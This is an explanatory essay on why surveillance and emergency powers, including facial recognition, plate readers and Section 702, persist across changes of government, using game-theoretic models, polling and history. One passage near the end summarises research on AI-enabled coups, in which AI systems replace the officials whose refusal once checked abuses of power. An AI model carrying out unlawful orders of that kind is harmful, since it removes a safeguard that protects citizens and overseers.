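# Partisan coalitions and the one-way growth of state AI enforcement powers

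## What a ratchet in state enforcement powers is

A ratchet in state enforcement powers is a pattern in which a power grows in a crisis, or under one government, and later shrinks by less than it grew, or not at all. Party politics affects this pattern, as recent votes on Section 702 show. This US law lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, including their messages to Americans. In 2024, with Joe Biden as president, Republicans cast most of the House votes against renewing it. In April 2026, with Donald Trump as president, Republicans cast only 22 of the 191 votes against, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries* (2026). Opponents and defenders had largely traded places, but the House voted to renew the law both times.

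The word comes from the mechanical ratchet, a gear that turns freely one way and catches when anything pushes it back. An enforcement power is the legal authority, data, software and trained staff that together let a state find people and act against them. Governments can now buy much of this ready-made, and a party sometimes backs the purchase because it expects the tool to be used mainly against people who vote for other parties. If that party then loses an election, the next government has the tool. The moment to watch is therefore turnover, when one governing party or coalition replaces another.

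### Four parts that move separately

Repealing a law may not end the enforcement power it authorized, because a power has four parts. The first is the legal authority, which is the statute, court order or internal rule that permits officers to act. The second is the data they have already gathered. The third is the software, along with the contract that pays a company to run it. The fourth is the staff, with their training and routines, such as checking a particular screen at the start of a shift.

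A legislature directly controls the first part, legal authority, but it controls the other three only if it remembers to address them. For example, if a city council bans police use of facial recognition, the police lose the authority to use it, but the photographs stay on the server unless the ordinance also orders their deletion. The contract runs to its end date unless someone pays to end it early. Detectives who have used the system for three years still know how, and probably know a colleague in the next county who can run a search for them. If a later council lifts the ban, the police can start again within days, which they could not have done the first time.

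A state's enforcement power can also shrink without a vote, because a statute can remain in law for years after the money for the enforcement software has run out.

Section 702 is a national example of parts of a power ending at different times. The law expired in June 2026, but *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that existing court orders let the agencies go on collecting until 17 March 2027, nine months later. That gap doesn't include any further time the agencies keep the data already in storage.

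### How the main tools work

Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. It then compares that list with the lists in a database and reports any pair whose similarity passes a threshold, which the police usually choose. Lowering the threshold finds more of the right people but also flags more of the wrong ones. Retrospective use starts from a stored image, such as a still from a shop's camera after a theft. Live use checks everyone who walks past a camera against a watchlist, so even a small error rate produces false matches in a large crowd. A system that wrongly flags one passer-by in 10,000 will flag about ten innocent people in a crowd of 100,000, whether or not anyone on the watchlist is there.

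Predictive policing software ranks places or people by estimated risk of crime to direct police attention. Place-based software divides a city into small squares and uses the type, time and location of past recorded crimes to list the squares to patrol on the next shift. Person-based software scores individuals, typically on their arrests, whether someone has already shot or assaulted them, and whom they associate with. Both rely on police records, which depend partly on where officers were already looking. If officers patrol a square because the software ranked it highly, and make arrests there that nobody would otherwise have made, the square ranks higher next month.

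A licence-plate reader photographs every passing vehicle, converts the plate to text, attaches a time and place, and checks it against a list of stolen or wanted cars. Nearly every check finds no match, but the system generally keeps those records too, for days or years depending on local rules. A search of that archive can show where a car spends its nights or which cars were outside a clinic on a given afternoon. Automated data analysis is the German legal term for software that joins separate police databases and searches them for links and patterns. It can produce a lead by connecting a witness's phone number in one file with an address in another, without collecting any new data.

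Once any of these tools exists, putting it to a new use takes little extra work. A police force that built its plate archive to find stolen cars can look for a migrant or a protester by running a different search, with no extra cameras. This is scope creep, the use of a tool for people, offences or purposes beyond those for which it was approved. It happens to laws as well as to software. *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, a report by Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, warns that measures written for grave threats to national security, such as offences that catch people while they are still preparing an attack, may become normal practice for general crime and "irreversibly embedded".

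### The five stages

Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman described a ratchet in British public spending in 1961. The best-known version is by the American economic historian Robert Higgs, whose *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) traces the growth of the US federal government through the world wars and the Great Depression. Higgs divided each episode into five stages. In the first, normality, government grows at an ordinary rate. A crisis then brings a sudden expansion, followed by a peak that lasts for a while. When the crisis passes, government shrinks. In the last stage, a new normality, ordinary growth resumes from a higher starting point.

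People who use the word "ratchet" loosely tend to drop two features of this scheme. Government does retreat after a crisis, so a few repeals do not refute a ratchet. Higgs also sets the baseline at the level that ordinary growth would have reached by now without the crisis.

Suppose a police force owns 100 plate readers and adds five a year. After a bombing it expands to 300, and four years later it has cut back to 180. The force can truthfully say it has removed 120 readers, but it still has 80 more than before the bombing. Ordinary growth would have added 20 of those, and the other 60 are left over from the crisis. If the force now buys none for twelve years, the old trend will catch up and the excess will be gone. If it goes back to adding five a year, it will keep having 60 more than it would have had without the bombing.

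Higgs also cared more about the scope of government than its size. A government that hires more soldiers is doing more of what it already did, but one that starts conscripting them has taken on a new kind of authority. Similarly, a police force that starts archiving everyone's movements has gained a new kind of power, while one that doubles its patrol cars has not, even if both changes cost the same.

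To explain the expansion, Higgs argued that citizens in a crisis want the government to act but would object to the full cost, so governments favour measures that hide it, such as drafting soldiers instead of paying the wages volunteers would demand. The usual explanation for the incomplete retreat is that agencies and their clients fight to keep what they have. Higgs thought this true but insufficient, because court doctrine and public attitudes also shift. People live under a control, find that elections still take place and that the worst warnings were exaggerated, and come to tolerate it.

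Both ideas also apply to surveillance. The one about hidden costs arguably fits surveillance better than it fits the original case, because conscripts notice the draft but hardly any drivers notice the camera.

The scheme leaves out political parties. Its crises affect a whole country, and it explains little about a power that one faction builds and another inherits.

### A test for before and after

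Whether a power has ratcheted depends on who the state may target, for which offences, with what data, and with whose approval. The test compares these limits before the power grew, at its height, and after a change of government. Comparing only the last two would make any cut by the new government look like a reversal, even if the power was still broader than it had been originally.

In a hypothetical city, police may at first use plate readers only to look for stolen cars. They can keep records for 30 days and need a supervisor's approval for each search. A mayor elected on a promise to fight crime lets them search for any driver in connection with any felony, extends storage to a year and drops the approval requirement. The next mayor, who campaigned against these changes, restricts searches to car theft and restores the approval requirement. But police may still look up any driver they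 connect with a theft, rather than only the stolen car, and the city still keeps records for a year. This is a ratchet because the second mayor reversed only part of the expansion, even though she could claim, with some truth, to have ended mass plate searches.

The four answers can't be combined well into one score, and trying would hide what is interesting about them. Written rules can also mislead. If the supervisor approves every request within a minute, the approval rule has barely changed anything, and the audit logs will be a better guide than the ordinance.

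### Perhaps the power lasts because it works

A power can also persist simply because it works and voters want it. The US government credits Section 702 with more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing, according to McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. The figure is the government's own, and it doesn't show how much the agencies would lose if they needed a judge's approval before searching the material for information about Americans. But it is still some evidence that the power is useful.

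The academic case against ratchets is more general. The law professors Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, argue that ratchet theories lack a mechanism that would let powers rise and stop them from falling. The theories also need implausible assumptions about the people who consent: if everyone knows that emergency powers stick, why does anyone agree to them? Posner and Vermeule think long-run changes in technology and population explain the growth of executive power better than a string of emergencies does, and they point out that individual rights may have been growing as well. Nor is it clear to them that a ratchet, if there is one, is bad. (The old level of power might have been too low.)

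It is fair to ask for a mechanism. For automated tools, the four parts provide at least some of one, since data, contracts and habits stay until somebody removes them. But that shows only inertia, and the public might have voted to keep everything anyway.

Counts of legislation give the ratchet some support but don't settle the matter. Bolleyer (2019), in *Have changes in counterterrorism legislation before and after 9/11 curtailed civil rights?*, coded counterterrorism law in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand and the UK from 1980 to 2013 and found 431 changes that tightened restrictions and 134 that loosened them. So legislatures do loosen restrictions, about once for every three times they tighten them. Britain, for example, relaxed a range of its rules from the late 2000s, after the burst of legislation that followed the 2005 London attacks. The count, however, gives a trivial amendment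 the same weight as a sweeping one. Surveillance and information gathering drew the most new restrictions of any area, but the marked shift there began before the attacks of September 2001. That timing favours Posner and Vermeule, because it is consistent with a slow trend driven by technology.

*Specifying the Outer Boundaries of Constitutional Self-Defense in Liberal Democratic States* (2026) tracks 148 types of legal limit on assembly, expression and association in 12 European democracies from 2000 to 2022. All 12 revoked their Covid restrictions on assembly, yet limits on assembly were slightly higher at the end of 2022 than in early 2019. On a graph, this looks almost exactly like Higgs's curve, but the increase came from changes that a few countries, including Latvia and Greece, made to their ordinary assembly laws during those years.

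The shape of the curve won't settle whether a power lasts because it is useful or because of inertia. Better evidence comes from cases where the two would lead to different outcomes. If a tool survives because it works, it should be at risk when an independent evaluation finds that it doesn't, or when the threat that justified it recedes. A tool's survival after a bad evaluation is therefore evidence of a ratchet. Sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, help because they force a choice. Renewal after open debate over published results is decent evidence of demand, and renewal at midnight with officials warning of attacks is much weaker evidence. The success of plate readers against car theft explains why a city keeps them for that purpose, but somebody has to make a separate case for using them on migrants. If nobody did, usefulness can't explain the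 expansion.

Finally, one can look at whose support changes, and when. In April 2026, 42 House Democrats voted to extend Section 702 for three years. Six weeks later, only seven voted for a three-week extension, according to the Washington Examiner's *House votes down FISA patch, risking first-ever lapse* (2026). In between, Trump had picked a loyalist, Bill Pulte, as acting head of the intelligence agencies. The program was no less useful in June than in April. A defender of those Democrats could reply that the value of a tool depends on who holds it. That is true, and it is a reason to write the rules for the holder one trusts least.

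### Who supports a new power

The coalition behind a new power usually extends beyond the party that gets the credit or blame. The governing party wants visible results and may expect its rivals' supporters to bear the burden. Police forces and agencies want the capability, and they often supply the evidence that it works. Vendors want the contract and then its renewal. Voters frightened by a crime wave or an attack want the government to respond, and installing cameras is one way to do so.

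The least visible members are the security specialists in the legislature, who sit on the intelligence committees, receive classified briefings and often agree with each other across party lines. Their colleagues defer to them. When the House passed its Section 702 extension in April 2026, several Democrats on the Intelligence Committee broke with their party to support it, according to the news outlet NOTUS. Another Democrat who voted yes, Brad Schneider, cited trust in the committee's veterans. Sledge reports that by November, after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, the party's senior members on the House and Senate intelligence committees wanted the outgoing Republican Congress to renew the law.

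An election removes only one of these groups. The police chief, the vendor's account manager and the committee veterans remain, and voters' fear fades, if it does, independently of the election. A new government that wants to give up an inherited power must overcome opposition from most of the coalition that built it, and by then the data has already been collected and stored.

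## Why parties support enforcement tools that their rivals may inherit

Governing parties buy databases and search software knowing that they may lose the next election and that these tools will still be running if they do. Short-sightedness explains some of this, but a party that looks ahead carefully can still support a tool that its rivals will probably use against it, if it believes they would build the tool anyway. A small model makes this reasoning exact and shows which beliefs the decision depends on. Its numbers are invented, so it can't predict whether a given government will buy cameras.

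### The decision to build

A faction in government gains *b* from using a tool now, in arrests, votes or a visible answer to a crime wave. If its rivals later take office and use the tool against its supporters, it loses *c*. The faction expects to stay in power with probability *p* and to lose office with probability 1 − *p*. Because the loss would come later, the faction multiplies *c* by *d*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it cares about the future.

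The last ingredient is *q*, the probability that the rivals would build the tool themselves even if the faction held back. In that case restraint would have spared the faction nothing, so only the remaining share of the loss, 1 − *q*, counts as a cost of building. Building pays when

*b* − *d*(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*c* > 0

Suppose the gain is 1, the possible loss is 3, the next election is a coin toss and *d* is 0.9. If the faction is sure that its rivals would never build the tool, *q* is 0 and the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.35, so building leaves the faction worse off by 0.35. If it thinks there is an even chance that they would, the expected loss halves to 0.675 and building leaves it better off by 0.325. The faction breaks even when *q* is about 0.26, so it benefits from building the tool if it thinks there is more than roughly a one-in-four chance that its rivals would build it themselves,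 even though the possible loss is three times the gain.

(The formula leaves out the value of still having the tool after winning again, because a party that wins again could build it then.)

A faction that puts its chance of staying in office above 63% will build the tool even if its rivals never would. A leader who cares little about what happens after the next election, perhaps because he is retiring, will also build it.

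But both parties can reason this way. If each uses the tool whenever it governs, and they hold office equally often, each gains 1 per term in office and loses 3 per term out of office, an average loss of 1 per term. If neither had built it, neither would have lost anything. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for it given what it expects of the other, and both end up worse off. The suspicion also tends to confirm itself, because a party that builds the tool out of distrust gives its rivals a good reason to distrust it.

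### Why the successor keeps it

Now suppose the rivals win, after campaigning against the tool. It belongs to them. If they repeal it, they give up *b*, the gain from using it themselves, and pay a further cost *k*: a fight with the police, a cancelled contract, blame for the next crime that a camera might have solved. In return they protect their supporters in case they lose office again, but only if the repeal holds. If *r* is the chance that the other side restores the tool on its return, repeal pays when

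*d*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*c* > *b* + *k*

With the earlier numbers and *k* at 0.2, repeal costs 1.2 in all. If the new government thinks there is an 80% chance that its opponents would bring the tool back, repeal avoids an expected loss of only 0.27, so the government keeps the tool. If it is certain that they wouldn't, repeal avoids a loss of 1.35 and is barely worth doing. Under these assumptions, repeal is worthwhile only if the chance of restoration is below about 11%.

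If a repealed tool has an 80% chance of being restored, the successor will keep it until its current benefit falls below 0.07, a fourteenth of what it was worth to the government that built it. The successor may therefore keep the software even if an evaluation finds it nearly worthless, because a small benefit is still better than going through a repeal that will probably be reversed.

In this model, a limit on a power works by making repeal last. Campaigners usually try to show how dangerous the tool is, which amounts to raising *c*. But doubling *c* from 3 to 6 only raises the benefit of repeal from 0.27 to 0.54, still less than half of what the party loses by repealing. Cutting the chance of restoration from 80% to 10% is enough to make repeal worthwhile. Deleting a database does this, because the next government can't recreate five years of records of people's movements. So does a court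 ruling that binds both parties, or a rule that neither can change alone.

Even if a repeal is sure to last, it appeals only to a government that puts its chance of staying in power below about 56%. New governments are often most confident just after a victory, when they also have the most votes in the legislature. By the time a government fears losing, it may no longer have the votes for a repeal.

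The model makes the crude assumptions that a party acts as a single mind and that a tool either exists or doesn't. A more serious problem arises when the tool falls mainly on people who can't vote, or whom neither party relies on. Then *c* is close to zero for both parties, so they always gain by building the tool and never by repealing it. The fear that a rival will inherit the tool protects only people whom some future government would not want to see harmed.

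### Theories in which fear of losing office does restrain

Besley and Persson's *The Origins of State Capacity* (2009) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In its model, a government that fears losing office invests less in the state. The model has two groups and two periods. The group that governs first decides how much to spend on the capacity to collect taxes and enforce contracts. The next government, which inherits that capacity, is chosen at random. When there is no pressing common need such as defence, the group in power taxes the other as heavily as the system allows and gives the proceeds to its own members. A group that expects to be replaced therefore has a reason to leave the tax system weak. Neither group invests in taxation at all if rulers heavily favour their own side, common needs are never pressing enough, and power changes hands often.

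In both models, fear of turnover deters a government from building enforcement tools. In Besley and Persson's model, however, the second government can use only what the first left behind (*q* is zero), so the first can deny its successor the tools by not building them. This is a fair assumption for a tax administration, which takes decades to grow, but a new government can subscribe to facial recognition software in its first months. The benefits of a tax office also come later, when another party may be in power, whereas a surveillance contract can produce arrests the same year.

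In Besley and Persson's model, turnover matters most where the winners can treat the losers badly, and less where institutions protect whoever is out of power. They count this as good news, since secure minorities can safely let the state grow. For enforcement tools, the implication is awkward for reformers. A warrant requirement (a rule that a judge must approve a search before it is made) reduces the harm from each use, but it also makes both parties more willing to acquire the tools. Whether that is a drawback depends on how well the safeguard survives a government that dislikes it. The evidence is thin, because the model concerns taxes and courts, and Besley and Persson knew of no systematic data on whether turnover matters more where minorities have less protection.

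The political scientist Terry Moe's theory of American bureaucracy starts from the same fear but predicts more agency-building, with awkward designs. Moe argued that a winning group knows its opponents will one day control the agency it is creating, so it protects the agency by writing very detailed rules, hiring professionals who guard their independence, limiting political oversight and giving the courts a larger role. These protections make the agency clumsier, which the group accepts so that the agency will survive. The approach suits the United States, where laws are hard to pass and just as hard to undo. In a parliamentary system, a new majority can usually rewrite the statute, so detailed drafting protects much less. In the model's terms, a parliamentary majority can repeal a law easily, and its opponents can restore it just as easily.

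Moe treats electoral uncertainty as a constant. In *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, de Figueiredo (2001) asked what happens when it varies. In his game, chance picks one of two groups to govern in each round. The winner puts its own programme in place and decides whether to overturn its rival's. If it overturns the rival's programme, it gets a payoff of 1 and the rival gets nothing. If it leaves both programmes running, each side gets some amount between 0 and 1. A group that ever overturns its rival's programme faces retaliation in every later round.

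Tolerance survives if the shared amount is large enough, and the threshold depends on the elections. With *d* at 0.9 and even odds, each side needs at least 0.55 to leave the other alone. A side that wins 80% of the time needs 0.82, because it has little to fear from retaliation. Close elections therefore make cooperation easier, contrary to the informal literature. In an extended version where groups can also spend resources to protect their programmes, only the weaker side does so when elections are lopsided. When elections are close, both sides make the same choice, whether or not that is to protect.

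This result is mixed for enforcement powers. In the game, cooperation means that each side keeps what the other created and adds its own. If the sides cooperate this way on surveillance, surveillance powers only grow.

But the same threat of retaliation can also support restraint. In a repeated game with the earlier numbers, where neither party has built the tool, a party that breaks the truce gains 1 now and then loses an average of 1 in every later term. At *d* = 0.9, those later losses add up to an expected 9, so keeping the truce is clearly better. The truce breaks down when one party expects to win more than about 72% of the time, because its expected later losses are then smaller than its immediate gain.

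The truce also works only if each side can see what the other is doing. De Figueiredo assumes that everyone knows all of each side's past moves, which is roughly true for tariffs or a broadcasting regulator. But governments often keep surveillance secret, so a party that suspects its rivals have already broken the truce may have no way to check.

### Does this supply the missing mechanism?

The model offers a mechanism, which Posner and Vermeule complain that ratchet theories lack, and the same mechanism addresses their puzzle about consent. People with the same preferences find building the tools worthwhile at *q* = 0.5 and repealing them pointless at *r* = 0.8, without anyone panicking or being deceived. They consent because they think refusing would protect them only if their opponents refused too.

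Posner and Vermeule could fairly reply that this explanation assumes high values of *q* and *r* without accounting for them, and that both would be low in a country where parties trust each other. Long-run technological change, the explanation they prefer, could also be why *q* is high, because when anyone can buy the software, everyone expects everyone else to buy it. The two accounts are then hard to tell apart, except by looking at what happens when one side commits itself to restraint.

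The law professor Mark Tushnet, responding to their article, proposed a different mechanism. An emergency may give officials new information, but it may also just remove the opposition that had held them back. Before September 2001, some officials already knew that foreign terrorists might attack and valued civil liberties less than most Americans did. The attacks let them enact the policies they had wanted.

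In *Emergencies and Political Change*, Posner and Vermeule (2004) accept most of this but dispute the pessimism. They argue that emergencies also make bad arrangements easier to change. The Civil War led to emancipation, the Depression led to Social Security, and the Second World War brought women into the workforce. They add that politicians use tricks in quiet times too, and that there is no obvious reason to expect worse motives in a crisis.

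That is a reasonable defence of emergencies but an odd argument against ratchets, since every reform on the list matters because it outlasted the crisis that produced it. The examples show that reforms persist and that persistence is not always bad. Tushnet's mechanism also explains an asymmetry that the model leaves out, which is that a crisis suddenly makes reforms easy to create, while hardly anything makes them as easy to repeal. Scandals come closest, but they happen only if someone discovers the wrongdoing.

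### Voters change sides too

Both halves of the model assume that voters reward a government for building enforcement tools but don't much reward a successor for repealing them. Polling on the US National Security Agency (NSA) supports this assumption, with qualifications.

In June 2013, days after the first leaks about the NSA's mass collection of phone records, Pew and *The Washington Post* surveyed 1,004 adults. According to Pew Research Center's *Majority Views NSA Phone Tracking as Acceptable Anti-terror Tactic* (2013), 64% of Democrats found the phone programme acceptable and 34% did not. In January 2006, when George W. Bush was president and the press had just revealed an earlier NSA programme, only 36% of Democrats had found that programme acceptable and 61% had not. Republican acceptance fell from 75% to 52% over the same period. Total acceptance rose only from 51% to 56% because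 the two shifts largely cancelled out.

The two polls asked about different things, however. The 2006 question described the agency "secretly listening in on telephone calls and reading e-mails" of people suspected of involvement with terrorism, without court approval. The 2013 question said that the agency "has been getting secret court orders to track telephone calls of millions of Americans". A Democrat could consistently reject the first because no judge was involved and accept the second because one was, while a Republican could accept the first because it was aimed at suspects and reject the second because it covered millions of people. Principle could therefore explain some of the change in opinion, but it would be quite a coincidence if it made both parties more supportive when their own president was in office.

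Opinion on other questions moved in the same direction. By late July 2013, Pew Research Center (2013) found that Republicans disapproved of the government's collection of phone and internet data by 50% to 44%, while Democrats approved by 57% to 36%. In 2006, most Democrats had supported news reports about secret anti-terrorism programmes and most Republicans had opposed them, but Pew reported that opinion in both parties had changed by July 2013.

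Reeves and Rogowski (2022), in *Political Regimes and Institutional Support*, put the same questions to the same 841 Americans in October 2016, just after that November's election, and in May 2017, because separate polls of different people can't show who changed their mind. The presidency passed from Barack Obama to Donald Trump during that period. Respondents were asked whether they agreed that a president has the "right to enact policies without having those policies voted on by Congress". Most disagreed both times. The share of Democrats who disagreed rose from 55% to 83%, while the share of Republicans who disagreed fell from 88% to 62%. Only 14% of respondents switched between agreeing and disagreeing.

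Reeves and Rogowski conclude that attitudes to presidential power are mostly stable, but their own figures show less stability on the question closest to enforcement, whether a president may decide how agencies carry out laws passed by Congress. Under Obama, 55% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans agreed. Seven months later, 30% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans did. The parties had traded places, and a quarter of respondents had switched between agreeing and disagreeing. A new president who wants to use an existing search tool on new targets usually needs this kind of authority, not a new law.

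The experimental evidence is bleaker. In a study described in *When it comes to executive actions, Americans' partisan and policy preferences trump constitutional concerns*, Christenson and Kriner (2016) told people that Obama had aggressively used executive power and asked whether presidents should be able to "bypass Congress and take action by executive order". Democrats strongly supported this and Republicans almost uniformly opposed it. Telling half of the sample that Congress was gridlocked changed the answers of independents but not those of partisans. In another experiment, half of the respondents read that Obama was trying to cap student loan payments through legislation and half read that he was acting alone. Support was 73% in the first group and 71% in the second, which was not a statistically significant difference. Republicans liked the policy much less than Democrats did, but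 neither party's support depended on whether he acted alone.

An emergency doesn't seem to change this. *Executive power in crisis*, an experiment with more than 8,000 US adults during the Covid pandemic, found that people judged a policy the same way whether the president imposed it or Congress passed it. Party and ideology predicted their answers, while how badly the pandemic had hit them or their state made no difference. The study's hopeful conclusion is that a crisis in a polarised country may not rally the public behind a stronger executive, because half the public won't support the person in office.

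Reeves and Rogowski's *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action* (2018) found that presidents do lose support when they act alone, especially among people who share their goals. People also tend to put more weight on principle when a question is abstract. Voice of the People's *Americans Want To Rein In Presidential Power* cites one poll in which 14% thought a president should be able to disobey federal courts, and another in which about 30% did when told that the ruling could get in the way of preventing a terrorist attack. The polls are separate, so the comparison is loose. Still, governments present enforcement tools to voters as the means to a particular end, and voters care least about procedure in that setting.

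All of this evidence is American, and most of it concerns presidents rather than police software. If the same pattern holds there, repeal is harder than the model suggests, because the voters most eager to abolish a tool are those whose party is out of power, and many of them lose interest once their party takes power and could abolish it.

### Who the tool is for

Support for enforcement powers also depends on whom they target. Surveys in the 1970s found that more Americans would let a communist or an atheist speak in public than in the McCarthy years. In 1979 the political scientists John Sullivan, James Piereson and George Marcus suspected that people had become less worried about communists rather than more tolerant. They asked respondents to name the group they liked least, and then whether its members should be allowed to hold rallies or teach in schools, and whether the government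 should tap their phones. Measured this way, much of the apparent gain in tolerance disappeared. People on the left and the right named different groups, and many on both sides were willing to restrict the groups they named.

The American communists had made the same choice a generation earlier. In 1940 Congress passed the Smith Act, which made it a crime to advocate the violent overthrow of the government or to help organise a group that did so. The following year the Justice Department used it against the Socialist Workers Party, whose members led a powerful truck drivers' union in Minneapolis. They were followers of Leon Trotsky, the exiled Soviet leader whom one of Stalin's agents had murdered in 1940. A jury convicted 18 of them in December 1941.

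The US Communist Party, which was loyal to Stalin, approved of the prosecution, and its newspaper backed it. The party regarded Trotskyists as fascist agents, and after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 it wanted nothing to disrupt the war effort.

In July 1948 the Justice Department indicted twelve leaders of the Communist Party under the same act. Eleven stood trial in New York, a jury convicted all of them in October 1949, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 1951. Prosecutors then pursued more than a hundred lesser figures. Even while the leaders were on trial in 1949, Paul Robeson, the singer and the party's most famous ally, spoke at a civil liberties conference against a resolution supporting the convicted Trotskyists.

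The communists had no power over the Justice Department in 1941, and the Cold War would probably have led to prosecutions whatever their newspaper had printed. In the model's terms, *q* was close to 1, and by approving they lost little except allies and the standing to object. Democrats held the presidency in both 1941 and 1948, but the enemy had changed, so a faction that watched only the elections would have missed the danger. *p* should therefore stand for the chance that the tool's owner continues to see the faction as a friend, which can fall without anybody losing an election.

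Congress never repealed the law, and an amended version is still in force. The prosecutions stopped because the Supreme Court ruled in 1957 that prosecutors had to prove defendants had urged people to act, not merely to believe something. Most of the remaining cases couldn't meet that standard, and no later attorney general could lower it by changing policy.

### What automation adds

The Smith Act cases needed informants, agents to run them, lawyers and months in court, which limited how many people the government could pursue. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for some 16 million people, and also depended on well over 100,000 informants. Software removes much of this labour. Once licence plates or faces are in a database, searching for one person takes almost no work and searching for 10,000 takes little more, so a government no longer has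 to decide which opponents are worth the effort.

Lower costs also raise *q*, the chance that the rivals get the tool anyway. Suppose automation makes a tool more dangerous in hostile hands, raising *c* from 3 to 5, but also makes it so easy to buy that *q* rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The expected loss from building then falls from 0.675 to 0.45, and the gain from building rises from 0.325 to 0.55. Both parties therefore want the tool more, even though it would do more harm to whichever one loses the election.

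A rival can buy the same software next year, but it can't go back and photograph last year's traffic. For the archive, therefore, *q* is close to zero, and building it gives the next government something it couldn't have got otherwise. Suppose that two-thirds of the loss of 3 would come from old records and one-third from the software, and that the rivals are certain to buy the software anyway. The expected loss from building is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9, nearly all of the gain. If the faction deletes its records after a few days, it avoids most of that loss but gives up whatever the old records were worth to it. A party that distrusts its successors but wants the cameras therefore has a selfish reason to insist on short retention.

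Automation also reduces the number of people who can refuse an order. In September 1972 John Dean, President Nixon's counsel, gave the head of the Internal Revenue Service, Johnnie Walters, a list of several hundred supporters and staff of George McGovern, Nixon's opponent in that year's election, and asked for tax investigations. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in his safe. Nixon had appointed both men, but the plan needed the tax service's cooperation, and their refusal was enough to stop it.

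Such refusals depend on somebody in the chain learning what the order is for. An auditor who receives a file on a McGovern fundraiser may recognise the name and wonder why it is there. If software scores every tax return and an official at the top can adjust the weights, auditors see only a list of high-risk cases that looks like last month's. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) consider the extreme case, in which AI systems replace officials outright. People who seized power in the past needed soldiers and civil servants to cooperate, and AI systems that could do their work would remove that need. Police officers who use a database still have to make the arrest, but they may know only that the system produced an address.

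Human officials often use their discretion badly. Officers look up former partners, protect friends and refuse lawful orders as well as unlawful ones. Software can log every search, which paper files did not, and its designers can make it reject a query that lacks a case number or a second official's approval. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems in government to refuse unlawful orders in a similar way. Such rules can outlast the officials who wrote them only if the next government can't easily switch them off, and a setting that an administrator can change in an afternoon has a very high *r*.

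## Emergency powers: the US National Emergencies Act and Israel's pandemic phone tracking

The damage an emergency power can do depends a good deal on who decides that the emergency is over. In 1976 the US Congress gave itself the power to make that decision, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling in a deportation case took that power away. In March 2020 Israel's government ordered the domestic security service to track phones to find people exposed to Covid. A new government that included some former critics of the tracking later revived it, and it stopped for the last time days afterward, in December 2021.

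### What Congress intended in 1976

In the early 1970s a Senate committee began studying how to end the state of emergency that Harry Truman had declared in 1950 against "communist imperialism". The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) recounts that the committee found three more emergencies had been left in force, over a banking crisis, a postal strike and currency controls. Each one kept in effect statutes that give a president extra authority during a declared emergency.

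The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the four national emergencies then in effect and set rules for new ones. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains that the president must send Congress a proclamation, publish it and name the statutes he intends to use. The emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Every six months, each house of Congress "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending it. Congress could also end it at any time by a concurrent resolution, which takes a simple majority in each house and no presidential signature. The act gave a committee 15 days to report such a resolution and the full chamber three more days to vote, so that party leaders couldn't keep it from a vote.

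The yearly expiry is a weak sunset clause because the president, who benefits from the power, can renew it alone. That left the two congressional checks to limit emergency powers.

The six-monthly review was the first check to lapse. In 1980 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee met twice to consider the emergency Jimmy Carter had declared over Iran, and wrote to him that it saw no reason to end it. The committee's chairman, Frank Church, had led the earlier committee whose work produced the act. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of another such meeting for the next 25 years. Congress now treats the clause as allowing a vote every six months rather than requiring one.

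### What *Chadha* removed

Jagdish Chadha came to the United States from Kenya as a student and overstayed his visa. The attorney general let him stay, but the House of Representatives overruled that decision by its own vote, using a clause in the immigration law. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held the clause unconstitutional, partly because the Constitution requires Congress to present legislation to the president, who may veto it. The same reasoning applied to any statute that let Congress control the executive by a vote that was not presented to the president. There were dozens of these, including the National Emergencies Act.

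In 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Senator Charles Mathias, who had co-chaired the emergencies committee and sponsored the change, told colleagues that it made little practical difference because a Congress and a president who disagreed would be "at the same point of impasse" either way. He was right only because *Chadha* had already made the old resolution unusable. Under the 1976 text, majorities in both houses could end an emergency without the president's agreement. Since the 1985 change, a president can keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators, even if the other 66 and the entire House want it to end.

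Congress first tested this arrangement in 2019. On 15 February Donald Trump declared an emergency at the southern border to pay for a wall that Congress had refused to fund in full. The House voted 245 to 182 to end it, and on 14 March the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, with twelve Republicans joining the Democrats. Under the original act the emergency would have ended that day. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of two thirds. In September the Senate voted 54 to 41 and the House 236 to 174 to end the emergency. Trump vetoed that resolution too, and the Senate voted 53 to 36 to override him, seven votes short.

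The parties then swapped roles over Covid. Trump had declared the Covid emergency in March 2020 and Joe Biden continued it, so Republicans now wanted to end it and Democrats to keep it. The Democratic majority in the House suspended the act's fast-track procedure for resolutions to end an emergency, which it could do because each chamber makes its own rules. The Senate voted to end the emergency twice in 2022, by 48 to 47 and then by 62 to 36, but the House took up neither resolution. Republicans won the House that November and passed a resolution in February 2023. The Senate then passed it too, and Biden signed it in April. Members of Congress had introduced 16 such resolutions by early 2025, and this is the only one that became law, which required a president willing to sign it.

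### Which emergencies survive a change of president

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 47 emergencies that a president declared or renewed in the year to 24 June 2026, and a few more whose status is unclear. Republican presidents declared 24 of the 47 and Democrats 23. In October 2019 there were 34 emergencies, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019).

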